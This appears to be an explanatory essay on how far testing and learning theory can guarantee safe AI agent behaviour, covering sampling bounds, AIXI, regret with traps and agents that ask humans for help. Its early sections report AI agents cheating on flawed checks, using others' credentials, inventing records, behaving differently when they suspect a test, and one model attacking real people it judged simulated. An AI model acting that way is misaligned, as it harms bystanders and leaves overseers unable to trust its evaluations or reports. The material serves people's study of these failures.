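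Anthropic, the developer of Claude, searched its records after four security incidents in tests of its models. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, or fewer than one per two million reviewed transcripts. But all four occurred in cybersecurity evaluations from a single outside partner, where Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The failure rate under those conditions was higher than the overall average, and no one could have learned this from the average alone.

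Small failure rates also add up over many tasks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat on a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is checked. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. At that rate, an agent with a hundred such opportunities a day would cheat almost once a day on average.

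The number of scenarios matters as much as the rate. Running one scenario a thousand times gives a good estimate for that scenario and almost no information about others. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of the situations agents meet, an agent with a perfect record could still cheat every time in up to 11% of situations.

### When deployment differs from the tests

A change in the mix of cases between testing and use is called distribution shift. Some shifts are harmless, and the effect of others can be bounded. If no kind of case is more than k times as common in deployment as in testing, the error rate rises at most k-fold. Suppose children make up 1% of the hospital's test cases, and the model's overall error rate is 0.1%. All its errors might be on children, which would make it wrong about one child in ten. If the hospital then opens a children's ward and children become 20% of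 its patients, the error rate could rise to 2%. If the tests included no children, this rule gives no limit on the error rate.

Training data do not determine how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, because many rules fit the data but give different results elsewhere. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned to recognize insects from photographs taken in nature and came to associate them with leaves. The model could fail when an insect appeared against another background, and more photographs of insects on leaves would not have exposed the mistake.

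Developers can't list in advance all the relevant situations for a general-purpose agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving staff limited access to a model that works on long tasks. The staff saw failures that the existing pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access until it had built new tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that modify tasks and environments in search of bad behaviour. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. Such auditing is a good way to find rare failures, but a search that finds nothing doesn't yield a 3/n bound, because the auditors choose their cases instead of sampling them.

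### Models that suspect a test

A sampling argument also requires that the model respond to a test case as it would to the same case in real use. Engineers can assume this when they test a bridge, but it is doubtful for current AI models, which often detect signs that they are being tested. In the extreme case, a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any number of tests and then fail in every real case.

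UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. As a rough calculation, suppose that only the other 4% of runs show how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test. A thousand runs without a failure then count as 40, and the 95% bound on the model's failure rate when it suspects nothing rises from 0.3% to 7.5%.

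A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. To look for an effect, Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during audits. It found signs that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

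A model that detects a test may behave worse in it than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a comparison by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, who measured how often six models respected warnings in a test of coding agents and in similar real tasks. The models mentioned being tested in 57–84% of test runs and 5–24% of real ones, yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain part of this gap. They succeeded in 61% of runs in which they correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, but in 23% of those in which they thought they had to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input. The test and real tasks were only approximately matched, and six models are a small sample.

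These results show that a test can overstate or understate how badly a model behaves in real use, which counts against simply assuming that real use is worse and adding a safety margin. OpenAI did find that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking models, but a safety bound has to give the failure rate itself.

A model that mistakes a real situation for a test can also cause harm directly. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking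 would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as evidence of a problem even when the model believed that nothing was real.

More realistic tests would help, but OpenAI found that a test environment that fools one generation of models may not fool the next, and that its models reasoned more about grading and oversight as reinforcement learning went on. Developers also cannot easily measure how much of the problem remains. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic has acknowledged that models may recognize tests more often than its researchers can detect.

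### When the agent changes what it meets

Unlike the hospital's model, which has no influence on which patient comes next, an agent affects what it meets next, so its errors are no longer independent. Suppose a delivery robot learns to steer from recordings of a human driver, and errs on 0.1% of steps along the recorded routes. Its first error takes it off the road, where it has no training, and it never gets back. On a journey of 100 steps, independent errors would ruin 0.1 steps on average, but the robot's errors ruin about 4.9, because an error at one step also ruins every step after it. For small error rates, the number of ruined steps grows roughly with the square of the journey's length, so a robot that seems reliable on short trips may still be useless on long ones.

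Testers can deal with part of this by counting a whole journey as one trial. The 3/n rule then applies to journeys and covers everything that follows from an early mistake. Zhu and colleagues similarly extend their bound to agents that take many turns, provided the environment responds by a fixed rule plus random noise. They exclude live online tools and environments that change after training.

Counting whole tasks works only if each task starts afresh. Maier and colleagues point to recommendation systems, which gradually change what their users want and so change the data they later receive. They expect such feedback to become stronger as AI systems become better able to change their surroundings. An agent that runs a company for ten years, changing its market as it goes, completes one trial in that time, and the 3/n rule gives no useful bound for n = 1.

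Regret bounds don't need independent samples, because a frequentist regret bound covers every environment in a class and accounts for how each one responds to the agent's actions. The designer must instead choose a class that contains the real world, or a close enough approximation, and that still allows the agent to learn.

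## Choosing which environments the guarantee covers

A regret bound applies only to the environments in the hypothesis class, so the designer of a warehouse robot has to decide in advance what kinds of warehouse the robot might work in. If the class contains a thousand level floor plans and the real building has a ramp, the theorem does not apply. A larger class could include buildings with ramps. A classifier needs only a little more data when its class grows, but adding a single environment can leave an agent that acts without any guarantee.

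Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons. In the environment the designer has in mind, button A yields a reward of −1 at every later step and button B yields +1. The designer then adds an environment where the effects are reversed. Either button is ruinous in one of these environments, and nothing the agent learns afterwards can help, so no agent has a useful regret bound over a class that contains both.

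A larger class also requires more computation, because the agent has to find a good plan for each hypothesis it takes seriously. Planning can be much harder than simulation. A computer can quickly simulate an environment whose state the agent sees only in part, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that finding a nearly optimal policy for such an environment is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

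### AIXI and the class of all computable environments

AIXI's hypothesis class is very broad: it contains every computable environment, though not worlds that contain another AIXI, because AIXI is not computable. The class includes both versions of the two buttons, so AIXI has no regret bound over the class, although it is Bayes-optimal by definition.

AIXI's prior gives the most weight to simple environments, meaning those with short programs, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. For prediction, the choice of language matters little. If a 300-bit program translates one language into another, no environment's description grows by more than 300 bits, and the limit on a Solomonoff predictor's total errors changes only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee, so a bad choice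 of language can make it do poorly even in simple environments.

Their main construction starts from any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They define a punishing environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary Solomonoff mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. Their new prior assigns this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the ordinary weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number. Every computable environment keeps a positive weight, so the new prior is still universal.

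With ε = 0.01, the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, so the agent is 99% sure that it is in the punishing environment. Departing from the policy then has an expected value of at most 0.0099, on a scale from 0 to 1. If doing nothing has an expected value of 0.02, AIXI does nothing. It never discovers its mistake, because the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations while it follows the policy. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Such a prior can keep AIXI playing the worse of two slot machines forever. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, it can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing.

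Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the dogmatic language is unnatural, but it is hard to find a test that rules it out. Requiring short programs that translate between the chosen language and a standard one would not always exclude it. For ε = 0.01, running ordinary programs in the dogmatic language takes only about seven extra bits. Translating the other way requires a description of the standard language, the policy and ε, which is also short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing. This test also requires someone to choose the standard language. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by weighting languages according to how easily they simulate one another, but the stable set of weights he was looking for does not exist.

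Limiting AIXI's computing power doesn't remove the problem. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with bounded program length and computing time, from taking any action.

Other claims for AIXI's optimality are also weak. Hutter had shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, some computable environment gives the policy high reward and gives the rival less once their actions first differ.

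The underlying problem is that AIXI explores too little to correct its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling (also called posterior sampling). Leike and Hutter discuss a similar remedy, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero in every computable environment, whatever the language. This result does not provide the missing guarantee, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current situation. An agent caught in a trap where no policy can earn any reward therefore meets the standard perfectly. BayesExp also must take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

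A smaller class of environments helps more. In ergodic MDPs, where the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does, the Bayes-optimal policy converges to optimal behaviour if the agent looks further ahead over time.

### A 20-digit password

Excluding traps is not enough to give a good bound over a rich class of environments. Kosoy shows this with a guessing game in which an agent enters binary digits into a terminal one at a time. After 20 digits, the terminal opens if they match a password. Otherwise it clears the entry and the agent starts again. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at the open terminal and 0 for every other step.

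The game has no traps. An agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in at most 39 steps. The worst case is when it has just typed a wrong first digit and must finish the entry before starting over. The game also has a short description, with a fixed number of bits for the rules and 20 more for the password. But there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible passwords, and a wrong guess rules out only that password. An agent that tries them one by one needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or 10.5 million key presses.

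To see what this rules out, let K be the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment, and let τ be its diameter, the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another. Kosoy's hoped-for regret bound over T steps has the form

K^α · τ^β · T^δ,

apart from logarithmic factors, with fixed exponents and δ below 1. The form is reasonable on its face. K measures how much there is to learn, and in bandit problems regret grows only with the square root of the information in the prior. The diameter has to appear because an environment with an enormous diameter is almost a trap.

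For a password of 40 binary digits, K is 40 and τ is 79, leaving out the rules. The bound K · τ · √T would then limit regret to about 3 billion over a trillion steps. But in that time the agent can try only 25 billion of the 1.1 trillion possible passwords, so it has a 2% chance of getting in, and its expected regret is about 990 billion. A bound with larger exponents would also fail for a long enough password, because each further digit doubles the number of possible passwords but adds only one to K and two to τ.

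This argument does not rule out a bound with a factor of 2^K, but for an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that factor has more than 300 digits.

No agent could guess the password faster, so *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* attributes the problem to how the guarantee is defined. Regret compares the agent with a policy that already knows the password, so an office assistant that does excellent work but never tries to open the company's safe has high regret if opening it would have earned more reward.

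### Separating structure from chance

Kosoy's proposed fix treats the password as random, like a die roll, rather than as something the agent should learn. This changes the agent's regret even when it doesn't change what the agent should do. If each of the million passwords is a separate hypothesis, regret is measured against a policy that knows the password. If the class instead contains the single hypothesis that the terminal drew its password at random, regret is measured against the best policy that doesn't know the password, so an agent that guesses systematically has no regret.

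Merging too many hypotheses would make every guarantee empty. If a designer merged the whole class into a single hypothesis, the Bayes-optimal agent would have zero Bayesian regret by definition. The player in the earlier example never tries slot machine B because it is very unlikely to be the better one. Merging the player's two hypotheses about B reduces the regret to zero, but the player still loses just as many coins if B is better.

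The designer therefore can't draw the line between structure and chance wherever is convenient. Kosoy draws it using algorithmic statistics, a branch of information theory. Any string of data can be described in many ways as a program and an input from which the program produces the string. The string's sophistication is the length of the shortest program among descriptions whose total length is within a small allowance of the minimum. A million coin flips need a description about a million bits long, but their sophistication is close to zero because the program only has to print its input. For a long password, the program would contain the rules of the game and the input would contain the digits.

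If P is the sophistication of an environment, its description contains about R = K + c − P random bits. Kosoy hopes for a regret bound of the form

P^α · 2^(ηR) · τ^β · T^δ,

where η is another constant. Structure now costs a polynomial factor, and only random bits cost an exponential one. For an environment with 1,000 bits of structure and 20 random bits, with α and η both equal to 1, the factor is about a billion. The factor of 2^K would have had 308 digits.

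Nobody has proved this bound, and even if it were proved, it would be very loose for ordinary places. A city's street plan contains thousands of arbitrary bits, which an agent can learn by driving around or buying a map, but they would raise the bound as much as the digits of a password would. Kosoy has a second version that looks more promising for such cases. It limits average regret over a family of environments, such as all cities with randomly drawn streets, and counts random bits only in the description of the family. It adds a factor for the family's dimension, a measure of how hard its members are to tell apart by exploring. The dimension could be modest for cities but would have to be enormous for passwords. This version is also a conjecture, and it depends on finding the right notion of dimension.

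### When planning becomes intractable

A good regret bound is of little use if no computer can run the agent. Small MDPs are tractable because a computer can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of states and, if there are no traps, an agent can also learn an unknown MDP efficiently. But planning and learning both take longer as the number of states grows, and the 20-digit password game has about a million states.

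Traps change this even when there are few states. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Bayes-optimal planning is NP-hard, and so is approximating it, even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses. For example, suppose an agent has to start a damaged pump by setting 50 switches in order, each up or down and only once. The pump has one of 200 equally likely faults. For each fault, any one of three switch settings starts the pump for good. If the agent reaches the last switch without starting the pump, the pump is wrecked.

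Each fault gives a deterministic MDP with only 52 states: one for each switch, one for the running pump and one for the wreck. Planning is therefore easy if the agent knows the fault. If it doesn't, it has to find the sequence of settings that works for as many faults as possible, out of about 10¹⁵ sequences. Generalized to any number of switches and faults, this problem is MAX-3SAT, a standard example of an NP-hard problem. The planning is hard only because the agent has to get every setting right in advance. If it could reset the switches after a failure, it could try a remedy for each fault in turn and would need at most 200 attempts.

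Approximation helps to some extent. If the three settings for each fault involve different switches, flipping a coin to set each switch works for seven eighths of the faults on average. Complexity theorists have proved that no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than seven eighths of the best possible result, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. Kosoy asks whether a similar best ratio exists for Bayesian planning in general. Designers could use such a result to work out how much performance an agent must give up to plan quickly in a world with traps.

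### The search for a frugal prior

AIXI's prior is rich and favours simple hypotheses, but nobody can compute with it. Priors over small MDPs allow fast planning and learning, but they can't express a sophisticated model of the world, and they usually don't favour simple hypotheses. Kosoy wants a prior that combines the advantages of both, which she calls a frugal universal prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists four requirements:

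- It gives simpler hypotheses more weight.
- It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world.
- A computer can find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis, ideally in time polynomial in the length of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
- When there are no traps, a fast learning algorithm has a good regret bound.

Putting a time limit on the programs in the Solomonoff prior doesn't meet these requirements, because the resulting agents are usually computable but still intractable. Kosoy suspects that a time limit imposed from outside fits badly with the way programs are built from parts, and she is looking for a language in which every description is manageable by construction. Neural networks may already learn with a prior of this kind, but nobody has shown this. In a later review of her 2023 text, she called the problem "very much open".

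Among the candidates, compositional polytope MDPs have the clearest result on planning. They are large environments built from small, trap-free MDPs by two operations, one of which combines parts that don't affect each other. If the parts are twenty machines with ten states each, and the total reward is a weighted sum of the machines' rewards, a planner can solve twenty ten-state problems instead of one problem over all the joint states.

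The other operation stacks a slow timescale on a fast one. Suppose a factory manager sets targets once a month and an operator adjusts a machine every second. The manager only needs to know what fraction of the month the machine spent in each condition under each setting. The attainable combinations of fractions form a polytope, a flat-sided region in a space of many dimensions, and the manager's decision amounts to choosing a point in it. The planner can therefore plan month by month without tracking every second. It can also calculate how much each short-term result is worth to the long-term plan, which gives "instrumental goal" a mathematical meaning.

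Under some conditions on the rewards, the optimal policy can be found in time polynomial in the length of the description, even when the number of states is exponential. This result applies only to planning in a known environment. Kosoy's 2023 text lists regret bounds for learning an unknown environment as future work, and her later review mentions only an unpublished draft on the subject by her MATS scholars. The description language is also restrictive, since real machines share power supplies and damage each other's parts.

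String machines are more expressive. They build automata, machines that read symbols and move between a finite number of internal states, out of diagrams from category theory, an abstract mathematics of composition. They are meant to let us measure an automaton by its description instead of its number of states, which determines the resources that older learning algorithms need. For example, an automaton that checks whether the 20th digit from the end of a binary string is a 1 needs 2²⁰ states to keep track of the last 20 digits, but can be described in a single sentence.

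String machines in their most general form can express any computer program, so they need restrictions before they can be useful for planning. The original framework had no general way to bound running time, and a machine's output could grow exponentially with its input. Cataltepe and Kosoy addressed this in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (2024) by attaching a measure of size to the objects a machine handles and requiring every operation to respect it. They proved elementary results about the running time and expressiveness of deterministic machines with finitely many states. These results cover only computation, and there is not yet a theory of how an agent would plan in such environments or learn them.

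Regular decision processes come from mainstream reinforcement learning theory, most of which assumes that the agent knows what the states are. In a regular decision process, however, the next observation depends on the state of an unknown automaton that reads the whole history, so the agent must also learn which parts of its past matter. In 2023, Kosoy proposed studying these environments under another name, hoping for a regret bound that grows with the number of states, the number of actions and the diameter.

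The password game is an even worse problem here, because it rules out any bound polynomial in the number of states. If the terminal shows only whether it is open, an automaton for the game must track how many digits the agent has entered and whether all of them were right. That takes 40 states for a 20-digit password and 80 for a 40-digit one, so doubling the number of states makes the search a million times longer. Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo avoid the problem by assuming that an agent acting at random has a high probability of reaching every state. This assumption fails in the password game, where a random attempt at a 20-digit password succeeds about once in a million tries. It also fails for many useful tasks, since random typing almost never produces a working program. Kosoy regards the assumption as a starting point that is clearly not general enough.

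Her own recent work approaches the fourth requirement, fast learning, from a simpler setting. A learner that builds its model of the world piece by piece has to work for a while with partial models, which leave some questions open. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2026) therefore studies online learning in which the learner may give several answers at once, such as "rain or snow" in a weather forecast. She proves that for any hypothesis class, the best achievable number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a constant, grows like √N or grows in proportion to N, apart from logarithmic factors. Two measures of the class's complexity determine which rate applies.

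One of those measures is new. In results outside the paper, Kosoy found that it behaves well under some ways of splitting a class into parts, a property piecewise learning needs. But in her post about *Ambiguous Online Learning*, she reported that her attempts to derive fast algorithms from this had produced little, and that she was more optimistic about other approaches.

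## Handling irreversible mistakes by asking a human

Even a prior that met all four of Kosoy's requirements would give good regret bounds only in worlds without traps, and the real world has plenty of them. An autopilot that crashes, for example, can't make up for it later. Since an agent can't safely learn about fatal mistakes by making them, it needs another source of knowledge, and several theorists have proposed letting it ask a human.

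### Why no learner can avoid every trap

Kosoy defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to the horizon. In an MDP, we can test each action for this using V⁰(s), the best value obtainable from state s in the limit as γ approaches 1, where only the long run counts. An action is safe if it preserves this value on average and unsafe otherwise. An action that wastes a million steps is therefore safe if the agent can then earn as much reward per step as before, but one that permanently cuts the attainable reward from 1 to 0.99 per step is unsafe.

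The two-button example suggested that no agent can learn to avoid traps in every environment. Kosoy's proof uses two environments, X and Y, which both have a start state with reward 1 and a second state with reward 0 that the agent can never leave. In X, action a keeps the agent in the start state and action b sends it to the second state. In Y, the actions have the opposite effects. The agent has no evidence before its first action about which environment it is in, so it chooses b with the same probability q in both.

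The best policy has value 1 in either environment. An agent that falls into the trap on its first move collects only the initial reward, worth 1 − γ, so its regret is γ. Expected regret is therefore at least qγ in X and at least (1 − q)γ in Y. These lower bounds sum to γ, so regret is at least γ/2 in one of the environments. As γ approaches 1, this bound approaches 1/2, whereas the regret of an agent that learns its environment must fall to zero. More computing power would not help, because the agent gets the evidence only after it has made the irreversible choice.

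### How standard theory avoids the problem

Most regret bounds rely on assumptions that rule out irreversible mistakes. A common one is that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. Many other bounds cover agents that act in episodes and return to a starting state after each one, as in a video game. In bandit problems, bounded rewards have the same effect, because a bad pull loses at most a fixed amount of reward and later rounds can make up for it.

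Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for episodic learning eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring. This does no harm in a simulator, but an agent running a power grid can't reset the grid after a mistake. Training the agent in a simulator first still leaves it exposed to any trap the simulator left out.

Some theorists settle for asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the agent eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. BayesExp meets this standard. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the standard is dangerous as well as weak. To become optimal in every computable environment, an agent must never stop exploring, because the best opportunities in some environments become apparent only very late. If the true environment offers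 no way to earn almost the maximum reward forever, then with probability 1, any given event either happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to cause it.

An agent that keeps exploring dangerous options ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, because small risks add up when taken repeatedly. If each exploration carries a 1% chance of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 of them is 0.7%. For a capable agent in the real world, Cohen and colleagues regard being unable to destroy itself as incapacitation, because it would mean a huge loss of ability.

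Practical algorithms have the same problem. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) compares learning methods as a hazard becomes harder to escape. Methods with resets kept learning steadily. Every method without resets got trapped increasingly often, including methods designed for safety and methods that learn to undo their own actions. The learned recovery manoeuvres worked while deviations were easy to reverse, but once the hazard pulled harder than the agent could push, no manoeuvre could free the agent.

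### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's remedy is to let the agent learn from a human advisor as well as from its own actions. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent and the advisor choose from the same set of actions. On each step, the agent either acts or delegates to the advisor, who then chooses an action. The agent sees both the advisor's choice and the outcome.

Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an unsafe action and, in every state, has a probability above ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. She calls such an advisor ε-sane. The second condition is fairly mild, since at ε = 0.1 the advisor may choose a poor but safe action almost nine times in ten.

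The agent knows the reward of each state and starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each hypothesis combines a model of the environment with a model of the advisor, who must be ε-sane in that environment. The agent then follows this procedure:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, draw a hypothesis at random according to current beliefs.
2. On each step, find the best long-run action under that hypothesis.
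3. Take this action only if every hypothesis still in play gives the advisor some chance of taking it in the current state. Otherwise, delegate.
4. Update the beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's choice.
5. Drop every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η, and rescale the rest.

If the agent drops the hypothesis it is following, it takes any action that passes the test in step 3 for the rest of the interval, and delegates when no action passes.

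This test keeps the agent out of traps as long as the agent hasn't ruled out the true hypothesis. Any action that passes is then one the real advisor might take, and the real advisor takes only safe actions. The agent doesn't need to have seen the advisor take the action before, because it can infer from the advisor's other choices what the advisor would be willing to do.

The procedure easily handles the mirror-image environments. The advisor presses a in X and b in Y. Suppose the agent draws X, whose best action is a. Hypothesis Y gives the advisor no chance of pressing a, so the agent delegates. The advisor presses a, the probability of Y drops to zero, and from then on the agent presses a without asking. The impossibility proof no longer applies because the agent now gets evidence before it has to act. (Kosoy also uses delegation against hypotheses that a hostile agent has shaped.)

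The agent needs to delegate only a limited number of times because each delegation is informative. When its proposed action fails the test, the agent gives probability of at least η to hypotheses under which the advisor takes that action with probability above ε, and at least η to others under which the advisor never takes it. Watching the advisor helps to distinguish these hypotheses, and Kosoy proves that the expected information gain is at least of order ηε. With N hypotheses, the agent's initial uncertainty is at most ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most about ln N / (ηε). For N = 100, η = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, this is about 46,000, apart from a constant factor.

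The agent drops hypotheses because a single far-fetched one could otherwise make it delegate again and again. But if it drops the true hypothesis, it is no longer protected from traps. Averaged over the prior, the probability of dropping the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), which is 9.9% in the example. Cutting η to 0.0001 lowers this limit to about 1% but allows ten times as many questions.

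### What the theorem guarantees

Kosoy proves that if γ is close enough to 1, the agent's regret under each of the N hypotheses is below

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4).

A is the number of actions, t measures how much loss a non-fatal mistake can cause, and C is a constant whose value the theorem does not specify. Regret therefore tends to zero as the agent looks further ahead, even though the environment contains traps and never resets. The agent also comes to outperform its advisor, because it learns from experience which safe actions are best. If all actions are safe, even an advisor who picks them at random can be ε-sane.

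The fourth root comes from two tradeoffs. Raising the threshold η reduces the number of questions but makes the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis. Lengthening the intervals makes the agent change plans less often but keeps it on a wrong hypothesis for longer. Kosoy balances these losses by shrinking η in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and lengthening the intervals at the corresponding rate. Halving the regret bound then requires a horizon 16 times as long.

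The table gives the horizon at which the bound falls to 0.1, with C = 1, ε = 0.1, two actions and t = 1. With probability at least 80%, the agent asks no more questions than the number in the last column, which comes from Kosoy's companion bound on delegations.

| Hypotheses | Horizon in steps | Time at one step per second | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 4 months | 7,900 |
| 10 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 17,500 years | 3.3 million |
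| 100 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 35 billion years | 6.6 billion |

The constant matters a good deal, since a C of 2 would make every horizon 16 times as long.

The agent asks the human less than once per thousand steps, even with two hypotheses. The main obstacle is the long horizon. Even for a class as small as 100 hypotheses, the theorem guarantees low regret only over a period longer than the age of the universe. Much of this length comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every hypothesis. If regret is averaged over the prior instead, Kosoy's theorem leads to a factor of N² rather than N⁶, and 100 hypotheses need about 10¹⁰ steps, or 350 years. These are upper bounds, and the algorithm may do far better in practice. Kosoy expects other bounds to be possible, for example in terms of the number of states, but leaves them to future work. As it stands, the theorem shows that an agent can in principle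 learn safely among traps, but it doesn't give a useful number for a realistic system.

### Maximizing the chance of no catastrophe

Kosoy's agent has to calculate with an explicit list of hypotheses, which is intractable for rich models of the world. The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) doesn't need such a list. In each round it sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, the paper's term for the advisor. The payoff of a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

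The product of the payoffs is a much stricter standard than their average. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every round loses only 0.001 per round, but its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 37%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's chance of surviving all rounds to approach the mentor's as the number of rounds grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to fall to zero. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in reality people can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

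To learn anything between questions, the agent must be able to apply advice about one situation to others. The model therefore assumes local generalization, which means that if the agent uses the mentor's action for one input on a different input, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's chance on that different input by at most L times the distance between the inputs. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot.

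This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one doesn't help in the other sections. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, for an average of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and guesses wrong in about 450,000 of them. Its chance of survival is roughly e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would survive for certain. Plaut and colleagues prove more generally that for any algorithm whose share of questions tends to zero, the worst-case gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's tends to 1.

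The positive theorem adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for ordinary online learning. The algorithm uses the method of weighted rules from online learning to limit how often the agent's choice differs from the mentor's. It also has the agent ask for help whenever the current input is too far from every stored input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. Local generalization then limits the damage from each remaining mistake, and there are few enough mistakes that the total added risk tends to zero. So if the agent can ask for help, a policy class it can learn when mistakes are harmless remains learnable when they can be fatal.

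An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. It defines regret by comparing the mentor and the agent when each runs separately from the same starting state, so if the agent falls into a trap, its regret includes all the reward the mentor goes on to earn.

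The proof splits this regret into two parts. One comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, and the other from ending up in worse states than the mentor. The second part is at most about T times the agent's excess risk in the catastrophe model. Because that risk tends to zero, the regret per step does too.

Convergence can be extremely slow. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, both regret and the number of questions over T steps grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, an agent running for a million steps asks on about 3% of them when n = 1 and 53% when n = 10. With n = 10, it would need 10⁴⁴ steps to bring this down to 1%. Convergence is slow because familiar examples have to cover the whole space of situations, which takes an enormous number of examples when the space has many dimensions. The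 researchers suggest starting with a set of recorded examples, which could greatly reduce the number of questions.

Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one can handle states it has never encountered and doesn't need a list of possible worlds. But the theorem guarantees only that the agent will match the mentor, so a safe but mediocre mentor may produce a mediocre agent.

The familiarity check is another weak point, because the theorem assumes that the agent measures distances between situations perfectly. Detecting unfamiliar situations is one of two central questions in Plaut's research agenda, and it is far from solved. He and his collaborators found that sophisticated detectors were ineffective at identifying when an agent was pursuing the wrong goal in a new setting, and that a simple heuristic did better.

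### Caution without a mentor

A deployed system may not have a human to ask, or the human may not answer in time. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. The agent starts with a policy that works in familiar conditions, and for each input it can follow that policy or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and teaches the agent nothing, while following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit.

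The algorithm defines a trusted region around the most familiar input, with radius ln T, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, the radius is about 13.8. The agent always abstains outside this region. Inside it, the agent follows the policy until it has enough evidence that part of the region is harmful. If the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the agent loses at most about 14 units of reward on a trial inside the region, which is small over a million rounds. The average regret per round tends to zero for any fixed distribution of independent inputs.

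Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution is necessary but not always enough. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that always follows its policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every input is very unfamiliar, no agent can safely test whether its policy works, and low regret is impossible.

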